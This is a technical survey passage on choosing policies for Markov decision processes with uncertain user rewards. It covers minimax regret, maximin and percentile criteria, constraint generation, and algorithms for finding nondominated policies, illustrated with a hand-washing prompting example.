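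- regret of f under reward r: Reg(f, r) = (max over g of r · g) − r · f
- pairwise maximum regret of f against g: PMR(f, g) = max over r in ℛ of (r · g − r · f)
- maximum regret of f: MR(f) = max over r in ℛ of Reg(f, r) = max over g of PMR(f, g)
- minimax regret: MMR = min over f of MR(f)

This can be thought of as a game in which the system chooses f, and then an imaginary adversary chooses the user's reward from ℛ and the policy g that the user would rather have had, to maximize the loss. If the system picks the policy that minimizes this maximum loss, and the minimum is δ, then no other policy could have given the user more than δ extra, whichever reward in ℛ is the true one.

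Each entry in the hand-washing table below is the most a user could lose by getting the policy in that row instead of the one in that column, when w can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

| Policy | Against P1 | Against P2 | Against P3 | Against P4 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1, prompt at once | 0 | 5 | 7 | 5.6 | 7 |
| P2, wait, then prompt | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0.6 | 3 |
| P3, never prompt | 8 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
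| P4, prompt after a long delay | 6 | 3 | 1.4 | 0 | 6 |

P2 is the best single policy, with a maximum regret of 3. The user with w = 1 loses 3 because they care only about completion, and P1 would give them 10 points instead of the 7 that P2 gives.

Randomizing does better. Suppose the system plays P1 with probability p and P2 otherwise. A user with w = 1 loses 3 − 3p, and a user with w = 0, who prefers P3, loses 2 + 5p. Both losses equal 2.625 at p = 1/8. Users in between lose less, because for a fixed policy regret is a convex function of the reward and reaches its maximum at a corner of ℛ.

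No policy can guarantee a loss below 2.625 for every user. Suppose the user has w = 1 with probability 5/8 and w = 0 with probability 3/8. A system that knew which user it had would earn 5/8 · 10 + 3/8 · 9 = 9.625 on average. A system that did not know would earn at most 7 on average, because no policy is worth more than that at the average weight of 5/8. It would lose at least 2.625 on average, so at least one of the two users must lose at least that much.

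*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) derives a similar pattern for the choice between a treatment and a control. The minimax-regret rule is deterministic if the sign of the treatment's effect is known, and it randomizes if the effect could be either positive or negative. But Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, points out that randomizing leaves part of the decision to a random number generator, which is difficult to explain to practitioners. Randomizing also helps only users who judge the system by its averages, for the reasons given for P4. A system that may not randomize is left with P2, which has a maximum regret of 3.

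Suppose the user then says that they prefer P2 to P1, so that w is at most 5/8. P1 is no longer better than P2 for anyone in ℛ, and the maximum regret of P2 on its own falls from 3 to 2. P2 can still do badly if the user cares mostly about independence, so the system should mix in some P3. If it plays P3 with probability q, a user with w = 0 loses 2 − 2q and a user with w = 5/8 loses 2.375q. Both losses are about 1.09 at q ≈ 0.46. One answer has more than halved the minimax regret and shifted the system from leaning toward prompting to leaning away from it.

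### Maximin

Most work on planning with uncertain MDPs uses a different criterion, maximin, which picks the policy with the highest worst-case value:

max over f of min over r in ℛ of r · f

In the hand-washing example, maximin picks P2 alone, because P2 is worth 7 to everyone and any mixture with another policy is worth less than 7 to somebody. Grand-Clément proves that if ℛ is convex, closed and bounded, the order of the maximum and the minimum makes no difference. The worst-case value therefore equals the most that the hardest-to-please user could get from any policy. In the example, the hardest users to please are those with w between 2/7 and 5/8, who cannot get more than 7. A user with w = 1 could have had 10, but this does not affect the choice.

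This makes maximin a poor guide to whether the system knows enough. When the user says they prefer P2 to P1, the maximin policy is still P2 and its worst-case value is still 7, even though the answer was informative. Regan and Boutilier cite this as an advantage of regret, which shows how much better the system could do with more information.

Maximin also depends on the zero point of each objective's scale. Suppose we measure completion from a baseline of 5, which lowers every policy's completion score by 5. The differences between the policies stay the same for every user, and so do the regret figures above. But P1 is now worth 2 + 3w and P2 is worth 7 − 5w, so the maximin choice changes from P2 alone to a mixture that uses P1 with probability 5/8. This is awkward because adding a constant to a user's rewards never changes which policy that user prefers.

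Regret has a milder version of this problem because it depends on the units. Suppose users have w between 0 and 0.8. If the two weights sum to 1, the minimax-regret policy is P2 with P3 mixed in about 11% of the time. Fixing the weight on independence at 1 and letting the weight on completion run from 0 to 4 describes the same users, but it scales up the losses of those who care about completion. The minimax-regret policy then becomes P2 with P1, rather than P3, mixed in about 42% of the time. Any criterion that compares losses or values across possible users requires a decision about how much a point is worth to each of them, and we can't determine that from users' answers about their own trade-offs.

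### Expected value and percentiles

A Bayesian system puts a probability distribution over ℛ and maximizes expected value. Since r · f is linear in r, the expected value of a policy is its value under the average reward. The system can therefore compute the average and solve one ordinary MDP, and it never needs to randomize. For a single choice of policy, expected value is usually easier to compute than minimax regret, although Regan and Boutilier suggest in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation* that minimax regret is often the easier of the two. The Bayesian system also has to update its distribution after every answer, which can take a lot of computation.

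Delage and Mannor, in *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, proposed a compromise between optimism and pessimism in 2007. Their percentile criterion also uses a distribution over rewards, but it maximizes the value y that the policy reaches with a chosen probability:

maximize y subject to Pr(r · f ≥ y) ≥ 1 − ε

With ε = 0.05, the policy is worth at least y to the user with 95% probability. If the rewards follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, then r · f is Gaussian too, and the problem becomes

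maximize μ · f − z · √(fᵀΣf)

where z is about 1.64 for ε = 0.05. This is a second-order cone program, which standard software solves efficiently. For general reward distributions the problem is NP-hard, as the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes. *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity* (2023) adds the objection that the method needs the exact distribution as an input.

Authors disagree about what the criterion guarantees. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) describes y as a high-confidence lower bound on the return, whereas Regan and Boutilier write that the percentile approach offers no bound on performance. Both are right in their own terms, because the criterion limits only how low the value is likely to be. It does not bound how low the value could fall in the remaining ε of cases, or how much better another policy would have been.

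The criteria can differ widely. For example, suppose one user in ten has w = 0, the other nine have w = 0.7, and the system cannot tell which kind of user it is serving.

| Criterion | Policy | Loss if w = 0 | Loss if w = 0.7 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | P1 | 7 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Percentile, ε = 0.10 | P1 | 7 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Percentile, ε = 0.05 | P2 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.74 |
| Maximin | P2 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.74 |
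| Minimax regret | P2, with P3 at probability 2/7 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.43 |

Maximizing expected value selects P1, which is worth 7.04 at the average weight of 0.63, compared with 7 for P2. This gains 0.04 but gives the worst available policy to the one user in ten who cares only about independence. The percentile criterion also selects P1 at ε = 0.10, because it can ignore exactly a tenth of the users, but it selects P2 at ε = 0.05. Minimax regret limits every user's loss to 1.43 but doubles the average loss.

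### Do implausible rewards drive the choice?

The last row of the table illustrates the usual complaint about minimax regret. Nine users in ten would be better off with P1 or P2, but the system chooses P3 two times in seven for the sake of the tenth. The policy would be the same if only one user in a million were like the tenth, because minimax regret does not use probabilities. Bayesian critics conclude that it is too cautious and that a decision-maker might as well write down a subjective distribution and use it.

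In *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) respond to this and other objections for systems that act on a user's behalf. They argue that a sensible distribution over the utility functions of a wide range of users is very hard to construct, while bounds are much easier to obtain and to compute with. Maximum regret also limits the average loss, whatever the true distribution is. And near-optimality on average is little comfort to a user whose own result is far from optimal. In procurement, for example, they note that clients of automated systems have objected to the risk of missing a better deal, even when that risk was low.

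Their most persuasive reply is that the system can ask questions. If an implausible reward is driving the choice, a question that rules it out will reduce the regret, and the criterion identifies which reward to ask about. In the small population, asking whether the user prefers P2 or P3 would separate the two groups completely and bring the regret to zero. In experiments by Boutilier and colleagues on one-shot decisions, relatively few questions reduced maximum regret to very low levels. (A later section covers how to choose the questions.) This reply doesn't help a system that has to act without asking questions. If such a system has good records of what its users want, expected value seems the better choice, perhaps with a limit on maximum regret to protect the minority.

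Another objection is that minimax regret violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, because options that the system does not use can change its choice among those it does. With w anywhere from 0 to 1, the best policy was P1 with probability 1/8 and P2 otherwise. If P3 became unavailable, a user with w = 0 could get at most 7.6, from P4, and would have less to regret. The best policy would then be P1 with probability 3/10, even though the system had never played P3. Leonard Savage, the statistician who introduced the criterion, could not offer a "categorical" defense of it. The objection has less force for a system with a fixed domain, since the set of policies does not change from day to day and it is reasonable to measure a user's loss against what the domain allows.

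### Why planning stage by stage fails

Dynamic programming, the usual way to solve an MDP, works backward from later decisions to earlier ones and treats each stage as its own small problem. Using it to find worst cases would make the adversary too powerful, because the adversary could choose a different reward at each stage, while a user has a single reward function that applies at every stage.

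Suppose the system plays P1 in the morning and P3 in the evening. Without discounting, a user with w = 0 gets 2 + 9 = 11 instead of 18 and loses 7. A user with w = 1 gets 10 + 2 = 12 instead of 20 and loses 8, which is the true maximum regret. A stage-by-stage adversary would set w = 0 in the morning, for a loss of 7, and w = 1 in the evening, for a loss of 8. No user can lose the total of 15, because each user's w is the same in the morning and the evening, so a system that planned against that loss would be guarding against an impossible case.

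Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, develop a dynamic program for regret and show that it is exact when the uncertainties are independent. When they are coupled, better solutions require more computation. Uncertainty about the weights on objectives is highly coupled, because the same few weights determine the reward in every state.

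### Constraint generation

Occupancy frequencies avoid the problem, because they cover all stages at once and meet a single reward function r. Minimax regret then becomes

minimize δ over f and δ, subject to r · g − r · f ≤ δ for every g and every r in ℛ

together with the flow constraints that make f a valid list of frequencies. This is a linear program, except that it has infinitely many constraints. Only the corners of ℛ matter, each with its own optimal policy g, but there can still be far too many of them to list. Regan and Boutilier therefore use constraint generation, also known as Benders' decomposition, which adds constraints only as they turn out to be needed. It alternates between two problems:

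1. The master problem finds the best f and δ for a short list of pairs (g, r). Because the list leaves constraints out, δ is at most the true minimax regret.
2. The subproblem takes this f and computes its maximum regret over the whole of ℛ. The result is at least the true minimax regret, and it comes with the g and r that cause it.

If the two numbers agree, f is optimal. Otherwise, the new pair goes on the list and the master problem runs again.

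In the hand-washing example, with w between 0 and 1, the list starts with the user at w = 0, whose best policy is P3. The master problem's solution is then P3, with δ = 0. The subproblem shows that P3 has a maximum regret of 8, at w = 1, where P1 would have been best. Once that pair is added to the list, the master problem's solution is to use P1 with probability 1/8 and P2 otherwise, with δ = 2.625. The subproblem also gives 2.625, so the process stops after two rounds.

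The master problem is hardly more difficult than an ordinary MDP. The subproblem is the bottleneck, because it multiplies two unknowns, the adversary's policy g and the reward r. Regan and Boutilier turn it into a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. A variable I(s, a) is 1 if the adversary's policy takes action a in state s, and 0 otherwise, with exactly one 1 per state. Let V(s) be the adversary's value from state s onward, and Q(s, a) the value of taking a there first. For a large enough constant M, the constraint

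V(s) ≤ Q(s, a) + M · (1 − I(s, a))

holds V(s) down to Q(s, a) for the chosen action and has no effect for the others. The program then maximizes the adversary's value minus r · f. With f fixed, everything in it is linear apart from the requirement that each I be 0 or 1. But there is one such variable for every pair of state and action, and the time to find an exact solution grows quickly. Regan and Boutilier found exact computation practical only for small MDPs.

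Their shortcut is to let the I variables take fractional values, which gives a linear program called the linear relaxation. With five actions, each I in a state could be 1/5, leaving a slack of 0.8M in every constraint on V(s). The resulting V is too high to trust, but the reward r that comes with it still belongs to ℛ. The system can therefore discard V and find the best policy for r by solving an ordinary MDP. This gives a loss that some feasible user would suffer, so it is a lower bound on the maximum regret.

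In tests on random MDPs, with 100 runs, the average relative error in minimax regret was well under 10%, and the error in maximum regret did not grow with the number of states. On a problem of dividing computing resources between two servers, with 90 states and 10 actions, each computation took less than three seconds. However, constraint generation with the relaxed subproblem may stop too early and report a δ lower than the regret a user could actually face, so it no longer guarantees a bound on the worst case. Another option is to run the exact method for a limited time, since the gap between the master problem and the exact subproblem shrinks fastest in the early rounds, and report the subproblem's figure, which is a safe upper bound.

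### What NP-hardness does and does not imply

Xu and Mannor (2009), in *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes*, proved that computing a minimax-regret policy is NP-hard when the rewards are uncertain. No algorithm can therefore solve every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

Minimax regret is hard to compute because, for a fixed policy f, the adversary maximizes a convex function of r, and the maximum could be at any corner of ℛ. If 50 rewards each have their own upper and lower bound, ℛ has 2⁵⁰ corners, or about a million billion. Under maximin, the adversary only minimizes the linear function r · f, so a linear program can find the minimum without checking every corner. Grand-Clément shows that the whole maximin problem is then a single linear program, even if the constraints tie rewards in different states together.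 The hardness result therefore does not apply to reward uncertainty in general.

The NP-hardness result also does not apply when ℛ has few corners, because one can list them, solve an MDP for each and put them all in the master problem, which then gives the exact answer in a single run. A corner of a set with three unknown weights lies where at least three constraints meet, so 20 constraints produce at most 1,140 corners. For any fixed number of objectives, this method takes polynomial time in the numbers of states, actions and constraints. The problem is hard because of the number of unknown weights, not the size of the domain, and this is a strong practical reason to describe users by a short list of objectives. Regan and Boutilier show that the computation is also polynomial if only a polynomial number of policies are optimal for some reward in ℛ, and the next section explains how to find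 those policies. Even when the exact problem is NP-hard, good approximations may still be possible.

Other restrictions can make minimizing maximum regret hard again. In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) consider a finite list of possible MDPs, which may differ in their dynamics as well as their rewards. They prove that finding even a single deterministic policy with the lowest maximum regret is NP-hard. If only the rewards differed and the policy could randomize, the problem could be written as a linear program.

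### Preparing several policies, or leaving some choices open

Lutz and colleagues study a system that learns which MDP it is in shortly before it acts, but can prepare only k policies in advance, for instance because each one needs approval or training. In their benchmarks, going from one prepared policy to two consistently reduced regret the most, often to near zero. The hand-washing example shows a similar drop. The best single deterministic policy is P2, with a maximum regret of 3. If the system can prepare two policies and learns w before choosing between them, the best pair is P1 and P3, which leaves out P2 and has a maximum regret of about 1.27, at w = 7/15.

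A designer can also set a limit on regret instead of minimizing it, and let people choose freely within the limit. *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (Song and Marrero, 2026) builds menus of recommended actions for MDPs with uncertain rewards and dynamics. The total loss must stay within the limit under every model in the uncertainty set, however someone chooses from the menus over time. When the uncertainty is independent across state-action pairs, finding a model under which the loss exceeds the limit is NP-hard, even if every menu has only one item, so the paper's algorithms use bounds on the loss that are easier to compute.

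The method was applied to simulated treatment of high blood pressure, with a limit of 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years, or about 11 days in full health. Of roughly 32 million American adults for whom more than one treatment was admissible, it certified a choice of treatments for 93.6%. Menus built without accounting for uncertainty in the forecasts met the limit for only 0.2%. The uncertainty here was about future blood pressure and cholesterol, not patients' preferences. But a menu also leaves room for preferences missing from the model, which a single minimax-regret policy does not.

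All of these methods need a domain small enough to write out in full. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains policies to withstand errors in a proxy reward, a stand-in for the true one. It proposes minimax regret as a next step for cases where the correlation between the proxy and true rewards is uncertain, and identifies estimating the occupancy frequencies as the main obstacle. In a small MDP, a linear program computes these frequencies directly.

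## The set of policies that are best for some user

Minimax regret compares the system's policy with every policy that a user might have preferred, but most of these comparisons are unnecessary. The system only needs to compare its policy with those that are best for at least one possible user. In the hand-washing example, no weight makes P4 (prompt after a long fixed delay) the best policy, so a user's largest loss never comes from not using P4. The set of policies that are best for some user depends only on the domain and on the feasible reward set ℛ, so a system can compute it before meeting any user and reuse it for all of them.

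### Nondominated and Pareto-optimal policies

A policy with occupancy frequencies f is nondominated if it is optimal for at least one feasible reward:

there is an r in ℛ such that r · f ≥ r · f′ for every policy f′

When w can take any value from 0 to 1, P1 (prompt at once), P2 (wait, then prompt) and P3 (never prompt) are each best for some users, so these three policies are nondominated, but P4 is not.

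P4 is nevertheless Pareto-optimal among the four. A policy fails to be Pareto-optimal only if a single rival is at least as good on every objective and better on one, and P4 has no such rival. It fails to be nondominated if every user has some better option, which need not be the same option for all of them. P3 is better than P4 for every user with w below 7/17, or about 0.41, and P2 is better for every user with w above 1/6, so between them they cover everyone. (If the system can randomize, the mixture of P2 and P3 described earlier beats P4, which is then no longer Pareto-optimal either.)

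At w = 2/7, every mixture of P2 and P3 is optimal, so infinitely many policies meet the definition, although nobody needs the mixtures to get the best value. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) therefore distinguishes the set of all policies that are optimal for some weights from a convex coverage set, which only has to contain one best policy for each weight vector and can be much smaller. P1, P2 and P3 form a convex coverage set. When a weight is zero, an inferior policy can also meet the definition, since a user with w = 1 is indifferent between (10, 2) and (10, 1). Apart from such ties, every nondominated policy is Pareto-optimal. Below, Γ is a list of nondominated policies without redundant entries.

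### The shape of the optimal value

Let V(r) be the value of the best policy for reward r:

V(r) = max over f of r · f

In the hand-washing example, V is the largest of 9 − 7w, 7 and 2 + 8w. As w increases, V falls along P3's line, stays flat along P2's and rises along P1's. V is piecewise linear and convex in any finite MDP. Each policy's value is linear in the reward, some deterministic policy is always among the best, and there are finitely many deterministic policies, so V is the maximum of finitely many linear functions. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes the same surface for weight vectors.

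Convexity means that V never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. V is 9 at w = 0 and 10 at w = 1, so we know without further planning that it is at most 9.5 at w = 0.5. (It is actually 7.) The policies already found give a lower limit, since the best policy is worth at least as much as any of them. Solving the MDP for a few rewards therefore bounds V from above and below at all the others.

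Operations researchers knew this shape from partially observable MDPs, in which the decision-maker cannot see the state and plans with a probability distribution over states. A plan's value is linear in that distribution. Regan and Boutilier adapted two algorithms for partially observable MDPs by replacing uncertainty about the state with uncertainty about the reward.

### Why the adversary needs only these policies

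For a given policy f, the adversary in a regret calculation picks a reward r and a policy g to maximize r · g − r · f. For any fixed r, r · f is constant, so the best g is an optimal policy for r. Any policy that is optimal for a feasible reward is nondominated by definition, so the adversary only needs to consider policies in Γ.

A system that has Γ can therefore do without the mixed-integer program that was the bottleneck of constraint generation. For each g in Γ, it solves a small linear program,

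maximize r · g − r · f over r, subject to Cr ≤ d

and keeps the g with the largest result. On random MDPs with three to seven states and five actions, Regan and Boutilier found that this took roughly a tenth of the time that the mixed-integer program took.

That figure excludes the time needed to find Γ. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, measured both parts and reported that finding Γ takes most of the time. This time is easier to accept than a slow regret calculation because the system finds Γ before the user arrives.

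### πWitness

The πWitness algorithm, which Regan and Boutilier published in 2010, builds Γ one policy at a time:

1. Pick any feasible reward, find its optimal policy, and put that policy both in Γ and on a list of policies to examine.
2. Take a policy f from the list. For every state s and action a, compute the frequencies that result from taking a once, at the start, in state s and following f from then on.
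3. Solve a linear program to look for a reward in ℛ at which this changed policy is worth more than every policy in Γ. Such a reward is called a witness, because it proves that Γ is incomplete.
4. If there is a witness, find the optimal policy for it, and add that policy to Γ and to the list. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the same change until no witness remains, then move on to the next change.
5. Stop when the list is empty.

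The changed policy itself never enters Γ. It only helps to locate a reward for which something is missing.

We can run the algorithm on the earlier problem of a person stalled at one step, where each prompt lowers the user's reward by c and always prompting is worth 3.75 − 1.25c. Suppose c is between 0 and 2, and start from c = 0.4, where always prompting is best. The only change to test is to wait once and then prompt. Waiting leaves the person stalled with probability 3/4 and the discount factor is 0.8, so the discounted number of prompts falls from 1.25 to 0.8 × 3/4 × 1.25 = 0.75, and the changed policy is worth 3.25 − 0.75c. This is better than always prompting whenever c is above 1, and the difference is largest at c = 2.

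The optimal policy at c = 2 is to wait every time, which is worth 2.5, so it goes into Γ. There is now no c at which waiting once and then prompting is better than every policy in Γ. The remaining change is to prompt once and then wait. This is worth 3.5 − c, which ties with the two stored policies at c = 1 and is worse than one of them at every other c. The list is now empty, and Γ contains two policies.

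A standard fact about MDPs guarantees that the algorithm does not stop too early. If a policy is not optimal for a reward, then changing its action in some single state, even just once, improves it. Suppose Γ is incomplete, so that at some reward r its best policy f is not optimal. Then some one-step change to f is worth more at r than f, and therefore more than everything in Γ. The linear program for that change finds a witness. The argument assumes that every state has some chance of being the starting state, since a change in a state where the process never starts would not affect the frequencies.

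The original formula for the changed frequencies contains a slip, which da Silva and Costa, in *A Geometric Approach to Find Nondominated Policies to Imprecise Reward MDPs*, corrected in 2011. Let f[s′] be the frequencies of the policy when it starts in s′, and let e be a list with 1 for the pair (s, a) and 0 elsewhere. The correct frequencies are

β(s) · (e + γ · Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · f[s′]) + (sum over s′ ≠ s of β(s′) · f[s′])

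The original formula's last term is (1 − β(s)) · f. Because f already includes runs that start in s, the formula changes the starting probabilities as well as the action. It therefore compares taking a in s with the policy's average value over all starting states, instead of with its value from s. The two formulas give the same result in the stalled-step example because every run starts in the same state.

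πWitness runs in time polynomial in the numbers of states, actions, constraints and nondominated policies. It solves up to |S| · |A| linear programs for each policy in Γ, plus one for each new policy it finds. Each program compares the changed policy with every policy in Γ, so the total running time grows faster than the size of Γ, which can be large.

### The region vertex algorithm

If Γ is too large to compute or to use, a system can store only part of it, Γ′. The cost of leaving policies out is the gap between the true optimal value and the best stored value. Its largest size over all feasible rewards is

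ε = max over r in ℛ of (V(r) − max over f in Γ′ of r · f)

In 2011 Regan and Boutilier introduced an algorithm that keeps track of ε as it adds policies. It divides ℛ into regions, one for each stored policy, where that policy is the best of those stored. Within a region, the best stored value is linear in r. V is convex, and a convex function minus a linear one is convex, so the gap is largest at a corner of the region. The algorithm therefore only has to check corners:

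1. Find the optimal policy at one corner of ℛ and store it.
2. List the corners of the stored policies' regions.
3. Solve the MDP at each new corner to find the gap there.
4. If the largest gap is within the allowed error, stop. Otherwise, store the optimal policy for the corner with the largest gap and return to step 2.

In the hand-washing example, we can start at w = 0 and store P3, whose region is the whole range from 0 to 1. At w = 1, P3 is worth 2 and the best policy, P1, is worth 10, so the gap is 8 and we add P1. The lines 9 − 7w and 2 + 8w cross at w = 7/15, which becomes the new corner. Both stored policies are worth about 5.73 there and P2 is worth 7, so the gap is about 1.27. A designer who could accept an error of 1.5 would stop with two policies. Otherwise, we add P2, and the gap is zero at both new corners, w = 2/7 and w = 5/8. The algorithm has found the complete set by solving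 five MDPs, without having to rule out P4.

On random MDPs with 128 states, the error fell below 1% of its initial value after 500 policies and to nearly 0.1% after 2,000. The algorithm was faster than πWitness on small problems, but the difference shrank as the number of reward dimensions grew. Its main advantage is that it reports ε at every step. Regan and Boutilier had earlier modified πWitness to examine the most promising policies first. On MDPs with 256 states and six reward dimensions, 500 policies were then enough to bring the error in minimax regret below 2%. But they could measure this error only by computing the exact answer, which somebody who needs an approximation cannot do.

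### From value error to regret error

The maximum regret of a policy f is the largest value of V(r) − r · f. If the adversary may only use policies in Γ′, the best stored value takes the place of V(r), which lowers the result by at most ε. This holds for every f, so it also holds for the f with the lowest maximum regret:

computed minimax regret ≤ true minimax regret ≤ computed minimax regret + ε

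The policy that the system chooses also has a true maximum regret of at most the computed figure plus ε. It is therefore within ε of the best possible. (Regan and Boutilier give the looser limit of 2ε for this last quantity.)

The error can be much smaller than the bound. Suppose only P1 and P3 are stored, so that ε is about 1.27. With w between 0 and 1, the adversary's worst cases are w = 0 and w = 1, where P3 and P1 respectively are best, and the computed minimax regret is 2.625, equal to the true value. The system plays P2 seven times in eight even though P2 is not stored, because Γ′ limits only the adversary and the master problem searches all occupancy frequencies for the system's policy.

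Now suppose the system has learned that w is between 0.4 and 0.5. P2 is best for everyone in this range, so the true minimax regret is 0. The calculation returns −0.8, because at w = 0.4 P2 is worth 7 and the best stored policy is worth only 6.2. True regret cannot be negative, but the error of 0.8 is within the bound. As ℛ shrinks, a list that was adequate at the start can lack the policies that now matter. A later section describes how a system can drop and add policies while it questions a user.

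### Other ways to build the set

Oh and Kim's algorithm moves through the space of rewards from region to region, where each region contains the rewards that make a given policy optimal. These rewards satisfy a set of linear inequalities, one for each state and action, which require that no other action in that state would be better. Each non-redundant inequality gives the region a flat boundary. The algorithm steps just across it, solves the MDP there to find the neighboring policy, and continues until it has crossed every boundary. Unlike πWitness, it never compares a candidate with all of Γ, so its running time is linear in the number of nondominated policies.

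They also give an approximate version, which follows random straight lines through ℛ and collects the policies it finds along them. On MDPs with 64 states, five actions and four reward dimensions, it came within 10% of the true minimax regret in 19 seconds, compared with 147 seconds for πWitness. However, it needed 575 policies, compared with 56 for πWitness. Each regret calculation solves a linear program for every stored policy, so πWitness leaves fewer programs to solve while the user is waiting.

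Da Silva and Costa work with value vectors instead of rewards. If the weights are unrestricted, the nondominated policies correspond exactly to the corners of the polytope of achievable value vectors. Their algorithm, πHull, starts with a small polytope inside the true one. For each flat side, it solves the MDP using the outward perpendicular direction as the weight vector. If the resulting policy's value vector lies beyond that side, the algorithm expands the polytope to include it. Otherwise, the side is part of the true boundary. When ℛ restricts the weights, the algorithm also checks that the direction corresponds to a feasible reward.

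The method's main weakness is that the number of sides grows exponentially with the number of objectives. Da Silva and Costa estimate that each additional corner adds around 32 sides with five objectives and around a million with ten, so they examine only some of the sides in each round. On MDPs with 50 states and five actions, this limited version took at most a quarter as long per policy as their variant of πWitness, and the policies it chose were about as good for computing regret.

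Alizadeh and colleagues' algorithm starts from a policy and computes an advantage for every state and action, which is the change in the value vector if the policy took that action in that state. Trying each change separately would produce up to |S| · |A| new policies at every step, so the algorithm groups advantages that point in similar directions and makes all the changes in a group at once. It keeps only the value vectors on the outer surface of the set found so far, and stops when new ones no longer extend that surface by more than a chosen precision.

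Their results show why the number of stored policies means little without an error figure. With 128 states and five actions, the method kept about 8 policies for two dimensions, 154 for three and 32 for four, while the average loss to simulated users rose from 0.0035 to 0.15 and then 0.52. The set for four dimensions was small because the search stopped early, not because few policies were nondominated.

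Optimistic linear support is a similar method to the region vertex algorithm, and both derive from Hsien-Te Cheng's 1988 work on partially observable MDPs. It also looks for the next policy at corners, which here are the weights where the best stored policy changes. But it ranks the corners before solving any MDP there, using the upper limit that convexity places on the optimal value. With P1 and P3 stored, the value at w = 7/15 cannot exceed 9.47, the height of the straight line between the known optimal values at 0 and 1. The possible gain over the stored policies is therefore at most 3.73. The actual gain is 1.27, but the upper limit takes little computation and is enough to decide which corner to try next or when to stop.

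The method in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) requires solving only one MDP. Li and colleagues prove that deterministic policies at neighboring corners of the polytope differ in their action in just one state, apart from coincidences that have probability zero if the dynamics and rewards are drawn at random. The method can therefore find all of a corner's neighbors by changing one state's action at a time and evaluating the resulting policies. Evaluating a policy takes much less computation than finding an optimal one, but there are many to evaluate, such as 512 for each corner in a domain with 128 states and five actions. Unlike optimistic linear support, the method also identifies which mixtures of neighboring policies are Pareto-optimal. Li and colleagues tested it only on domains with five or eight states and three or four objectives.

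### Combining stored policies with successor features

All of these methods treat a stored policy as something to follow from start to finish. A system can get more out of the same policies by switching between them from state to state. To do this, it needs each policy's value vector for every state and action, not just for the start of the process. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the policy's successor features:

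ψ(s, a) = expected discounted total of the reward vectors after taking a in s and then following the policy

For a user with weight vector w, the value of taking action a in state s and then following a stored policy is ψ(s, a) · w, so the system can evaluate every stored policy for a new user without further learning. In each state, generalized policy improvement, which André Barreto and colleagues introduced, chooses the action with the highest value under any stored policy. The resulting policy is at least as good as the best stored policy and sometimes better. For example, a system that has stored "always prompt" and "always wait" might prompt at the tap and wait at the towel.

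Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, show that successor features and the value vectors of multi-objective MDPs are the same thing, and use optimistic linear support to choose which weights to train on. They prove that if the stored policies form a convex coverage set, the combined policy is optimal for every weight vector. If the set is incomplete, the loss is at most the smaller of two numbers. One is the error ε of the stored set. The other is

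2/(1 − γ) · φ · (largest distance from any w to the nearest weight vector already solved)

where φ is the largest length of a reward vector. With γ = 0.95 and φ = 1, the factor in front of the distance is 40, so a user whose weights are 0.01 away from a solved weight vector loses at most 0.4.

In a small grid world where a submarine weighs the value of a treasure against the time to reach it, combining three stored policies was enough to recover the entire convex coverage set. In a simulated robot arm with four targets, where neural networks estimated the successor features, Alegre and colleagues' method reached its best performance after learning five policies. The competing methods still fell short of that performance after learning three times as many.

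### How large the set becomes

The size of Γ depends mainly on how many numbers describe the reward, and much less on the number of states. Regan and Boutilier showed this in 2010 with 20 random MDPs per setting. The reward was a sum of terms, one for each of a few yes-or-no facts about the state, with two unknown numbers per fact.

| States | Numbers in the reward | Nondominated policies (average) | Average time for πWitness |
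|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.06 seconds |
| 8 | 4 | 3.8 | 0.15 seconds |
| 16 | 4 | 7.2 | 0.4 seconds |
| 32 | 4 | 8.0 | 1.2 seconds |
| 64 | 4 | 11.3 | 4.9 seconds |
| 64 | 2 | 2.1 | 1.1 seconds |
| 64 | 4 | 10.2 | 4.6 seconds |
| 64 | 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 64 | 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

The first five rows come from one experiment and the last four from another. Regan and Boutilier call the reward in the first experiment two-dimensional, but it depended on two facts, which they count as four dimensions in the second. When the dimensions are counted the same way, the two results for 64 states agree well. The counts behind the averages varied widely between MDPs, and with eight numbers the standard deviation was 5,514 policies.

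Multiplying the number of states by 16 roughly tripled the number of policies, while going from two numbers to eight multiplied it by about 3,000. With a single fact, only the difference between its two numbers matters, because adding a constant to every reward does not change which policy is best. The best policy then makes the fact true either as much or as little as possible, which explains the average of about two. By the same reasoning, the eight numbers in the last row amount to only four independent differences, which were enough to produce thousands of policies.

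These times are mainly of historical interest. By 2012 Oh and Kim could find all the nondominated policies in MDPs with 64 states and what they count as four reward dimensions. There were about 10,700 of these policies on average, out of more than 10⁴⁴ deterministic policies in such an MDP. Even with faster enumeration, that is still a lot to search through every time a user answers a question.

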